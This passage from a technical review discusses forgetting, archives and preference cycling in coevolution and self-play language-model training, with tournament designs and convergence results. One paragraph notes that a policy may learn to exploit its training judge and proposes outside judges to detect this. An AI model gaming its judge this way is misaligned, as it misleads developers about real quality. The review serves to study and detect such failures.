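| $M_3$ | 55 | 62 | 50 | 41 | 51 |
| $M_4$ | 42 | 54 | 59 | 50 | 49 |

Each new model beats its predecessor, winning on 60%, 62% and 59% of the prompts, so a developer who looked only at the last opponent would report three successful rounds. $M_3$ has made historical progress over $M_2$, since it averages 58.5% against $M_1$ and $M_2$, compared with 55% for $M_2$. $M_4$ has made only local progress. It averages 51.7% against the three earlier models, less than $M_3$'s 55.7%, and it loses to $M_1$. The results against outside models hardly change and end a point below where they began.

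### Displaying a whole run

Coevolution researchers have two standard ways to display such results. Cliff and Miller proposed the older one, "current individual against ancestral opponents" (CIAO), in 1995. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and each score sets the shade of one cell in a triangular grid. If progress is steady, the shading changes smoothly, because each individual beats older opponents by wider margins. If there is regular cycling, the shading should form diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones, and beats even older ones.

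The *master tournament*, which Nolfi and Floreano introduced in 1998, plays each individual against opponents from every generation, including later ones. In the table above, the four columns for $M_1$ to $M_4$ are a master tournament, and the cells on and below the diagonal are a CIAO plot.

A full tournament takes a lot of computation because the number of matches grows with the square of the number of generations. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used only every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of matches from 250,000 to 2,500. They also found the coarser grid easier to read. A lost ability appears as a break in the pattern, where a champion loses to an opponent that an earlier champion could beat. A long stretch of nearly identical columns suggests that a population has settled on one type and is only refining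 it.

Irregular cycling and random drift look the same on a CIAO plot, a flaw that Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) demonstrated with rock–paper–scissors in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*. They coevolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations, defining each player by its probabilities of choosing the three moves. With this simple encoding, the populations cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands after they blurred and filtered it. When cycling is irregular, the plot instead shows a patchwork of rectangles that looks like tartan, as it does under random drift.

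This matters because tartan was the most common pattern in the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found. Ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had read tartan as evidence of cycling. A patchwork of wins and losses between a language model's checkpoints would be just as ambiguous, because the model could be dropping and relearning strategies, or it could be drifting because its judge no longer distinguishes good answers from bad. To tell which, one has to examine the answers themselves, much as Cartlidge and Bullock tracked which move the best players favoured.

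Neither display can establish global progress, because all the opponents come from one run. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend playing individuals from separate runs against each other.

### Forgetting and the hall of fame

*Forgetting* is a drop in a candidate's performance on tests that its ancestors passed and that it no longer faces. It happens because losing an ability does not lower a candidate's score once no opponent exploits the loss. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a well-known problem of self-play, in which an agent overfits to a single opponent and can no longer beat its past versions.

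A language model can also forget even when its opponents stay the same, because training on one kind of prompt changes its answers to other kinds. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even with a perfect, unchanging judge.

The classic remedy is the *hall of fame*, which Rosin and Belew proposed in 1997. The algorithm stores the best individual from every generation and draws opponents from them at random, so a new individual has to cope with old opponents as well as recent ones. An archive turns local progress into historical progress by putting past opponents back among the current ones.

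Individuals that get better at beating earlier versions don't necessarily get better in general. Nolfi and Floreano evolved robot predators and prey either against only the current opposing champion or against a "hall of fame" that also included past champions. As expected, the robots evolved with a hall of fame beat their own ancestors more reliably. But in the more complex settings, they lost to robots evolved without one.

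Miconi calls the cause "ossification". As the archive grows, each new champion makes up a smaller part of it. If an individual meets ten opponents drawn at random with replacement, the newest champion is among them about 40% of the time when the archive holds 20 champions, but only about 1% of the time when it holds 1,000. Selection then works almost as if the tests were fixed, and the benefit of changing opponents disappears. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, add that such an archive tends to contain only a few distinct kinds of opponent, and that robots overfit to those.

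A shorter memory avoids ossification but has its own weakness. If an archive keeps only the last few champions, these are often near-copies of one another, as Miconi and Channon point out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, so they add little variety. Several recent self-play systems compromise by keeping old opponents and controlling how often each one appears. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the latest checkpoint appears with a fixed probability and all earlier ones share the rest equally. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, has agents play their current selves in 80% of games and stored versions in the other 20%. It draws stored version $i$ with a weight proportional to

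$$(1 - \hat{p}_i)^{1/2}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the current agent's estimated win rate against it. An old version that the agent beats 40% of the time therefore appears about two and a half times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Such a scheme spends little effort on opponents that have become too weak to teach anything, and it brings an old opponent back when the agent starts losing to it.

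### Four algorithms compared

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison of these remedies. The predators and prey were simulated wheeled robots in a walled arena three metres square. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey within 1,000 steps, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. The prey could drive slightly faster than the predators, which kept either side from winning completely.

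The robots' neural networks learned by a method closer to the training of a language model than ordinary evolution is. The algorithm made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent network, tested each in ten episodes against ten opponents, and used the scores to estimate a gradient for adjusting the parent. Four versions differed in how they chose opponents and which networks they kept:

- *Archive* is the hall of fame. It had one parent network on each side and drew opponents uniformly from all past champions.
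- *Maxsolve\** is an adaptation of de Jong's MaxSolve algorithm. It also had one parent per side, but its archive held at most 25,000 opponents. It removed members that did no better than another member against opponents from any of ten phases of the run.
- *Archive\** evolved ten populations side by side, all feeding one shared archive, so that the archive would contain more varied opponents.
- *Generalist* had no archive. It kept 80 parents on each side, and every 20 generations it took copies of ten of them to evolve against a small set of opponents. It then tested the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaced one of the worst parents only if it did better on this larger test.

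Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each algorithm ten times, for 75 billion evaluation steps per run, including the steps Generalist spent on its extra tests. They then held a master tournament between robots from eleven points in each run. All four algorithms made long-term progress, even by the stricter check of playing robots against opponents from later in the run. But only Generalist improved in every phase. The others got worse in some phases, though they improved in more.

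One would expect the final robots to do better the older their opponents are. For Generalist, this held consistently over all ten phases. For Archive and Maxsolve\*, it held only over the last four, and for Archive\*, only over the last three for predators and the last five for prey.

To compare the algorithms, Nolfi and Pagliuca played the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from each run. Generalist's predators and prey both did significantly better than those of every other algorithm. Archive\* beat Archive, and Maxsolve\* did not differ significantly from Archive. Two of Generalist's predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other algorithms, and two of its prey did equally well against the other algorithms' predators. But one good Generalist predator spun harmlessly in place when a certain prey moved back and forth.

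Generalist probably succeeds because it tests each change against more opponents. If a change helps a predator against the ten prey it is training against but makes it worse against the other seventy, an ordinary algorithm keeps the change, whereas Generalist discards it. Simione and Nolfi, who introduced the method, compare this to using a validation set, the data that machine learning researchers hold back to detect overfitting. They also choose varied training opponents by grouping those that are vulnerable to the same strategies and taking the best of each group.

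The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, however. Generalist had 80 parents per side, while Archive and Maxsolve\* had one, so some of its advantage may come from keeping many different robots. The experiment also had no version in which robots faced only their current opponents, so the results don't show whether using a hall of fame is better than having none, which was Nolfi and Floreano's question in 1998. All of the evidence comes from one task.

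A preference loop could copy the validation step without keeping 80 models. After each round, the developer would compare the old and new checkpoints on opponents and prompts not used in training, and keep the new one only if it did better. Yuan and colleagues did part of this when they used Claude 2, a judge from outside the loop, to choose when to stop. But they compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, so they could not have detected a slow loss over several rounds.

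### What an archive can guarantee

Whether an archive can be designed so that progress never reverses depends on the solution concept. Miconi reports a result by Ficici, who calls a solution concept *monotonic* if historical progress under it always implies global progress. With a monotonic concept, a champion that loses its place will never regain it, however many new opponents appear. Nash equilibrium is monotonic, and so is Pareto dominance under certain conditions, but the highest expected result is not.

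The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows why. If the only known answers are A and B, A has the higher average, 0.53 against 0.48. When C appears, B takes the lead with 0.63. Then a fourth answer, D, appears. It loses to A 90% of the time, beats B 70% of the time and ties with C. A's average becomes 0.63 and B's 0.55, so A is champion again. The search had to return to an answer it had replaced as champion, even though there were no errors and every earlier answer was kept. A was the Nash equilibrium all along, because it beats every other answer head to head.

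| Method | Solution concept | What cannot get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Highest expected result | Nothing for certain, though historical progress is likely |
| MaxSolve | Highest expected result | The number of known tests that the stored candidates pass |
| Incremental Pareto-coevolution archive | Pareto-optimal set | Coverage of known tests, and of all tests under further conditions |
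| Complete record of past opponents | Nash equilibrium | The champion's standing against all opponents |

MaxSolve's guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, to save space, the algorithm discards candidates that pass fewer of the known tests, and some of these might have passed more of the unknown ones. De Jong accepted this but argued that the search would eventually find such candidates again. As Miconi points out, that may happen only after the search has covered most of the possible opponents.

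The guarantee for Nash equilibrium also requires the algorithm to keep every past opponent and compare new candidates with all of them. The equilibrium may be a random mixture of strategies. A language model could represent such a mixture by answering each prompt with a randomly chosen checkpoint, but running many checkpoints at once would be expensive.

The common losses in preference training maximize the expected result, or something close to it. Adding old checkpoints to such a training loop may well help, but it can't guarantee global progress.

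### Evidence from language models

Self-play against frozen copies can produce very uneven abilities in a language model. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a model to play a seeker-hider game against a frozen copy of itself. In 50-round matches, the trained model earned about 27 points against a simple rule that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. It earned about −1 against an opponent that models the other player's reasoning, and about −11 against GPT-5.4. Its performance also didn't rise steadily across the run's six checkpoints. Because the model can look strong or weak depending on the outside opponent, it is better to test it against several.

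In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) looked for losses that rising scores might hide, and called what they found "self-improvement reversal". They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five iterations on four sets of problems, covering common sense, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The models wrote 50 answers to each problem, and the researchers checked these against known correct answers. One training scheme fine-tuned the models on the correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the third alternated between the two.

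Accuracy rose under every scheme and then levelled off or dipped after four or five iterations. With repeated DPO, the model Mistral-7B had these results at its best iteration:

| Problems | After initial fine-tuning | Best with repeated DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.8% | 71.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 13.9% | 15.3% |
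| Programming (MBPP) | 35.2% | 37.0% |

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the improved Mistral models could do anything new. They took the problems that a later version solved but the first version had failed, and gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved almost all of them at least once. This suggests that training had mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. The test is easy to pass, though, because 64 random guesses at a multiple-choice question would almost always include the right answer.

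Other abilities declined. Answers became less varied under all three schemes. When Wu and colleagues trained on school mathematics and tested on algebra problems from the harder MATH set, accuracy fell under both schemes that included fine-tuning on correct answers. Accuracy rose under repeated DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had improved on simple problems at the expense of difficult ones. Their measure of the gap doesn't quite prove this, because it is relative to accuracy on the easiest problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the relative gap would widen even though the model had improved on both.

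These results show that rising scores on the training task can hide losses elsewhere, but they aren't evidence of coevolutionary forgetting. The models were scored against an answer key that never changed, so the losses must have come from training on narrow problems. The results also show that replacing a faulty judge with a correct one isn't enough to prevent losses.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested an archive directly, though on programs written by a language model and not on the model itself. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which each tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and an evolutionary algorithm selected among them. The aim of each round was to produce a new warrior that could do well in a battle against all the earlier champions.

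With only one round, the method produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Over many rounds, the warriors became more general. The researchers tested them against 317 human warriors not used in the rounds, so the results are a fair estimate of global progress. One of the strongest warriors beat or tied about 85% of human opponents.

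Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Using the latest ten instead of only the latest one reduced the number of intransitive cycles by 77%. But generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even with a single past champion. The archive's clearest benefit was therefore less cycling, and changing opponents seem to have been enough for some global progress. The warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, which the researchers partly expected because each newcomer has less influence on a growing set of opponents. This looks like ossification, although the warriors still improved.

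An archive can be used to train the language model itself, either by having old models supply rival answers or by reusing old data as training pairs.

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the published code for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) drew rejected answers equally from the two latest models, although the algorithm in the original paper uses only one. To see whether this matters, they trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, for three iterations each way, with the same slight pull towards the original model.

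| Average over six standard tests | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers from the latest model | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Rejected answers from the two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

With one past model the average hardly changed, and with two it rose by about one point. School mathematics accounted for just over half of the final difference (21.2% against 18.1%), while the score on a broad knowledge test was slightly lower. Drawing on all past models brought small further gains in writing and the humanities and a slight loss in reasoning. Alami and colleagues call this promising from the third iteration onwards. These are small effects on a small model, and three iterations give an archive little time to help or to become rigid. The chosen answers always came from people, so the experiment is also weak evidence about loops in which the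 model judges itself.

Replaying old data is the approach of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on human preferences. It then uses the model's own probabilities as the judge. An answer's score is $\beta \log R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is, as in the DPO loss, the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The score is high if the last round of training made that answer more probable. After a correction for length, the best and worst of several answers form a new pair. Because this score only approximates human preferences, relying on it alone could make the model forget what it learned from people. DICE therefore draws a fraction $\gamma$ of each round's training pairs from the original human data and the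 rest from the new pairs.

Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gained 8.02 and 9.35 percentage points on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark measures general answer quality, so the gains don't show whether replay prevented the loss of particular abilities. A hall of fame brings back old models as opponents, but the current judge still decides who wins. Replayed human preference pairs keep their original labels, so they also preserve part of the original standard. Replay may therefore be more valuable than a hall of fame when the judge changes with the policy.

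### A master tournament of checkpoints

Forgetting is most likely when each round trains only on new answers from the latest policy, the prompts cover fewer skills than the model has, and the reference model is updated every round. Many loops that train on self-generated preferences meet the first and third conditions by design. A master tournament would show whether they forget in practice.

Suppose the loop runs for ten rounds. The developer saves the starting model and the result of every round, which makes eleven checkpoints, and sets aside 500 prompts that never appear in training. Some of these prompts should test skills that the loop doesn't train. Each checkpoint answers each prompt once, for 5,500 answers in total. Judging all 55 pairs of checkpoints on every prompt takes 27,500 comparisons, or 55,000 if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any bias toward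 the first answer. If that is too many, using every second checkpoint cuts the number of pairs to 15.

The judge that trained the policy can't be the only one in the tournament, because the policy may have learned to exploit it. At least two judges from other model families should make the same comparisons, and people should check a sample. Where answers are verifiable, as in mathematics and programming, a program should mark them. The training judge is still worth including, because if the policy improves steadily according to that judge but not according to the outside judges, it has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

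The tournament should also include a few opponents from outside the run. The best are checkpoints from a second run with a different random seed, as in the cross-tests between robots, along with some unrelated models. Without outside opponents, the tournament can show historical progress but not global progress.

The developer reads the grid one old opponent at a time, comparing how successive checkpoints do against it. Their win rate should rise or stay level. With 500 prompts, chance can produce a difference of about six percentage points between two win rates, so smaller drops mean little. A larger drop that every outside judge confirms means that the policy has become worse at something. Breaking the results down by skill shows what, and the developer can then repeat the prompts for that skill several times with both checkpoints to confirm that the later one fails more often.

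## Cycling when preferences are not transitive

A later checkpoint can lose to an earlier one even if it is no less capable. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to brief ones, chatty answers to detailed ones, and brief answers to chatty ones. Because these preferences are intransitive, a policy that keeps moving towards whatever beats its current answers will cycle from brief to detailed to chatty and back to brief, beating its predecessor in every round.

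Forgetting, random drift and a noisy judge can all look like cycling in a tournament of checkpoints. A policy that has forgotten something does worse on questions with checkable answers, while cycling may change only a policy's style. A cycling policy also wins clearly more than half its comparisons with the previous checkpoint, compared with about half for a policy that drifts at random. Apparent cycles that come only from a noisy judge disappear when the judge repeats each comparison many times.

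Noise alone can produce many circular judgments. Suppose three answers have a true order, and the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 69% of the time, as a single hidden score per answer would imply. If the judge compares each pair once, the three results are circular 22% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. A measured rate of circular judgments therefore means little without an estimate of the rate that noise would produce.

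### Why fixed scores cannot cause cycling

A frozen judge whose preferences follow from one score per answer, stated or hidden, puts all answers in a single order, which leaves no room for a ring. The answer with the higher score then has the higher win rate against any mixture of opponents. In a loop that uses IPO and replaces the reference model every round, the odds between two answers change as follows:

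$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} \;+\; \frac{w_t(A)-w_t(B)}{\tau}$$

$w_t$ is an answer's win rate against the policy in round $t$. If A scores higher than B, the last term is positive in every round, so the odds of A over B keep rising and the policy can't return to an earlier mixture. Cycling therefore requires a judge whose comparisons no set of scores can reproduce or whose scores change between rounds.

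A cycle in win rates among policies, such as training checkpoints, doesn't prove that the judge's preferences are intransitive. Suppose the judge always prefers the higher-scoring answer. Policy X gives answers that score 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, Y gives answers that score 1, 6 or 8, and Z gives answers that score 3, 5 or 7. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible pairings, even though all three policies average 5. Testing whether the judge is intransitive requires comparing individual answers to the same prompt.

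### Three styles in a ring

In this invented example, each figure is the chance that the style in the row beats the style in the column.

| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chatty | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The Nash equilibrium is to use each style a third of the time, since no style then has an advantage. The policy starts with 50% brief, 25% detailed and 25% chatty answers, and $\tau = 0.2$. Against this mixture, brief answers win 50% of their comparisons, detailed ones 55% and chatty ones 45%. The update multiplies each style's probability by $e^{w/\tau}$, where $w$ is its win rate, and rescales them to sum to one. This is the *multiplicative weights* rule, a standard method for learning to play games. After one round, the policy gives 49% brief, 32% detailed and 19% chatty answers.

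The table below shows the rounds in which one style reaches a peak, along with the average of all policies up to that round.

| Round | Brief | Detailed | Chatty | Average so far (brief, detailed, chatty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 39%, 42%, 19% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 25%, 39%, 36% |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 37%, 27%, 36% |
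| 20 | 4.6% | 93.1% | 2.3% | 38%, 36%, 26% |
| 28 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 97.0% | 28%, 38%, 34% |
| 37 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 34%, 29%, 36% |
| 48 | 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.3% | 37%, 35%, 28% |

The latest policy spirals outward, with each style in turn taking over more completely than the last, but the average policy over all rounds moves slowly and unevenly towards one third for each style. This is because a style's log-odds are the running total of its past advantages, so its average advantage is the change in its log-odds divided by the number of rounds. The log-odds grow much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average advantage shrinks towards zero.

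Researchers often measure distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*. In a game like this one, the gap is twice the amount by which the best reply's win rate exceeds 50%. Detailed answers beat the starting policy 55% of the time, so its gap is 0.10. By round 48 the loop has made its latest policy much easier to beat. Chatty answers beat it almost 70% of the time, so its gap is about 0.40. The average policy has a gap of only 0.03.

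Smaller steps would slow the spiral but wouldn't stop it. Chen and colleagues, in their analysis of repeated IPO, let the reference model be a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the current policy and the rest to a fixed original model. A share $\lambda$ of the compared answers comes from the current policy. For a ring in which each style wins by a margin $a$ over 50%, they prove that the policy can't settle on the equal mixture if

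$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

The example has $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ and $a = 0.2$, so the left side is about 1.33. Whenever $\alpha$ is 1, as in most self-generated loops, the left side exceeds 1 however small the steps are. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 reduces the left side to 0.97, and a policy that starts close to the equal mixture then returns to it. Their guarantee for every starting point would require a much lower $\alpha$, below about 0.13 in this example.

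### Making the last policy settle

Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2023 as a way to train on preferences that no set of scores can represent. Instead of maximizing a reward, it looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The Nash-MD algorithm first learns a model of pairwise preferences, then improves the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The mixture pulls the policy back as it starts to cycle. The last policy then converges quickly, but to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes distance from the reference model. If the reference model gives mostly brief answers, the trained policy will lean towards them too.

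*Self-play preference optimization* (SPPO), from 2024, is simpler. The policy answers each prompt several times, the judge estimates each answer's win rate against the others, and training raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to that win rate. This is the multiplicative weights rule from the example, so SPPO's guarantee covers only the average policy. Developers normally deploy the last policy.

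Later methods try to make the last policy converge by anticipating the opponent's next change. An *extragradient* update takes a provisional step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and then uses those win rates to update the original policy. In the ring example, a plain update near the equal mixture moves the policy about 15% farther from it each round, while an extragradient update moves it about 12% closer. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* and prove that the last policy converges.

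*Optimistic* multiplicative weights saves a step by reusing the win rates from the previous look-ahead. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that it can reach the original game's equilibrium without a pull towards a reference policy. They compare how many updates each method needs to reduce the duality gap to $\delta$, ignoring constants and minor factors. The comparison includes magnetic preference optimization (MPO), which adds such a pull.

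| Method | Updates needed | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | $1/\delta^2$ | Average |
| MPO | $1/\delta^2$ | Last |
| EGPO | $1/\delta$ | Last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | $\log(1/\delta)$ | Last |

Making the gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many updates for a method in the first two rows and about ten times as many for EGPO. The optimistic method needs only a fixed number of extra updates, a rate called *linear convergence*.

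This rate holds only after an initial period, which can be long if some answers are rare in the equilibrium. The steps must also be small, and the step in the ring example is twice the permitted limit. More restrictively, some equilibrium must give every possible answer a positive probability, which requires every answer to win exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium. The three styles meet this condition, but adding a fourth answer that loses to all of them, such as a string of random characters, would break it. A language model can produce many such answers, so the theorem probably doesn't apply directly to language models.

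Chen, Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods only on random games with 10 or 100 possible answers. They lacked the computing resources to test fine-tuning on a large language model. When a neural network represented the policy, the optimistic method did better than the others, while SPPO and MPO failed to converge, perhaps because each round allowed only ten gradient steps to solve the inner problem.

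### Good answers that the policy never tries

These convergence results assume that the algorithm has access to all the win rates. In practice it has them only for answers it samples, so a policy can look unbeatable just because no answer that beats it has been sampled.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show how costly this can be. They study a standard method that samples answers from its own current policy, and construct a game on which it fails. If $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the reference model, the method is likely to stay a fixed distance from equilibrium until the number of samples approaches the order of

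$$e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ this is about 150, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 72 billion. A weak pull lets the policy move further from the reference model, even toward answers that the reference model almost never produces, and ordinary sampling may take that long to find them.

Their repair adds an *explorer*, a second policy trained to favor answers whose win rates are still uncertain. The algorithm compares the explorer's answers with those of earlier policies. It also adds a term that raises the probability of the policy's recent answers, which keeps the extra exploration from destabilizing training. With both changes, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. The explorer is a little like Hillis's parasites because it searches for weaknesses that the current opponents don't expose.

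A practical version, which replaces the explorer's exact search with an approximation, beat the other methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute. This is evidence that exploration helps, but higher benchmark scores don't show that it prevents cycling. The exponential growth is a worst case, and nobody knows how close ordinary prompts come to it.

### Separating quality from style

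Real preferences are likely to combine an overall order with some circular parts. A judge might prefer every correct answer to every incorrect one, yet have circular preferences among the styles of correct answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, write the log-odds that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ as the sum of two parts:

$$s(y,y') = \underbrace{r(y)-r(y')}_{\text{transitive}} \;+\; \underbrace{v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

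The first part is an ordinary score for each answer. In the second, each answer has a list of numbers $v$, and the matrix $W$ combines two such lists so that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. An earlier model used only the second part. Huang and colleagues prove that, however long its lists are, there are some rings for which it can't also represent an answer that beats every member, which is easy to do with a separate score.

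Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. A is still best and C still worst, but a single score per answer would imply that A beats C 90% of the time. The shortfall comes from a cyclic part too weak to reverse the order. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) likewise notes that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part outweighs the transitive one.

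Huang and colleagues first train the policy mainly on the transitive part and add the cyclic part later, so that the policy learns general quality before finer distinctions. Their two-part preference model, a small one based on Gemma-2B, improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. Policies trained with it also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard than those trained by SPPO with either part alone. But the researchers built their cyclic test data artificially from an existing preference data set, so the experiment shows that the model can represent rings, not that rings are common. A developer who only wants to prevent cycling could train on the transitive part alone, but this would ignore any genuine ring in people's preferences.

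### How common are rings?

Human votes on whole models show little sign of intransitive preferences. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Compared with giving each model a single score, statistical models that allow intransitive preferences reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse on pairs of models absent from the data used to fit them.

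One score per model does fail in another way, by underestimating how decisive votes are between two versions of the same model. The log-odds of those votes were 1.37 times what the scores implied. The better version still wins, so this creates no ring of preferences. But the votes cover many prompts, and averaging over them could hide rings among the answers to a single prompt.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, under certain assumptions, when at least three people rank answers at random, the probability of a ring in their majority preferences approaches one as the number of answers grows. The proof shows only that at least one ring is likely to exist, not how many there are or whether a policy would ever produce the answers in them.

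Researchers have directly measured non-transitivity in language-model judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three models, showing each pair in both orders. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a non-transitivity rate for GPT-4o, using its average verdict on a five-point scale.

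| Judge | Share of triples with intransitive preferences |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Coin flips, for comparison | 25% |

Stronger judges contradict themselves less, and GPT-3.5-Turbo does little better than chance. All three judges are now old models, and their rates aren't strictly comparable because definitions differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when the three models it was comparing were of similar quality. This matters for preference training because a policy's answers to one prompt are often close in quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

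In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. The share of circular triples stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas in their model of noisy scores it falls towards zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems that these contradictions are more than noise. They drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, and a random group has, on average, the same share of circular triples as the whole, whatever causes them.

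Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer a better test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating every comparison with four wordings and with the options in both orders. The violations of transitivity were too large for any single ranking plus random noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

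Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent orderings. Majority votes can form rings for the same reason, since a group can be inconsistent even when each voter is consistent. Their mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit was effectively a single ordering, so switching can't explain every violation. Their test also detects preferences like the 75%, 75% and 60% example, which break the rules of a noisy score without forming a ring. The results show that judges' inconsistencies have structure, but not how many of them could make a policy cycle.

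### Has any training run cycled?

Benford and Lehre note that researchers have seen cycling or instability in image generators trained against a rival network and in AlphaStar, a system that learned the video game StarCraft II partly by playing itself. But no published run of self-generated preference training on a language model appears to have shown a full cycle.

The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who simulated repeated IPO on preferences built from human ratings of answers on several qualities. They kept 118 sets of four answers to the same prompt whose preferences formed a ring, and 4,924 sets with a strong consistent order. On many of the 118, the policy oscillated over 3,000 simulated rounds, and it oscillated more strongly when the loop relied more on its own policy. However, the researchers picked a quality at random for each comparison, so one pair might be compared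 on helpfulness and the next on length. This creates rings that a judge with one steady standard might not have. The simulation also stored the probability of each answer separately, unlike a language model.

Real runs may be too short to show a cycle. *S-SPPO* (2026), a recent variant of self-play preference optimization, trained for three rounds. In the ring example, the policy takes about twelve rounds to complete one cycle near the equal mixture, even though each style beats the next by a wide margin. If each style beat the next only 55% of the time, a cycle would take about 44 rounds. A three-round run could therefore cover part of a cycle and look like steady improvement.

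Even if cycles occur, they may not be the most harmful failure. Bucci and Pollack compared intransitivity with focusing, or overspecialisation, in the numbers game. Contrary to their expectations, focusing in a transitive game could cause coevolutionary algorithms more trouble than intransitivity did. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems has the same underlying structure as the numbers game, so the result is relevant beyond that game. Intransitivity probably did less harm partly because the intransitive version of the game keeps a clear direction of improvement, so a population can go in circles and still improve overall. Similarly, a language model might alternate between brief and chatty answers while both become more accurate, but a model that loses its mathematical ability because no prompt tests it has nothing to offset the loss.

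### When to expect cycling, and how to detect it

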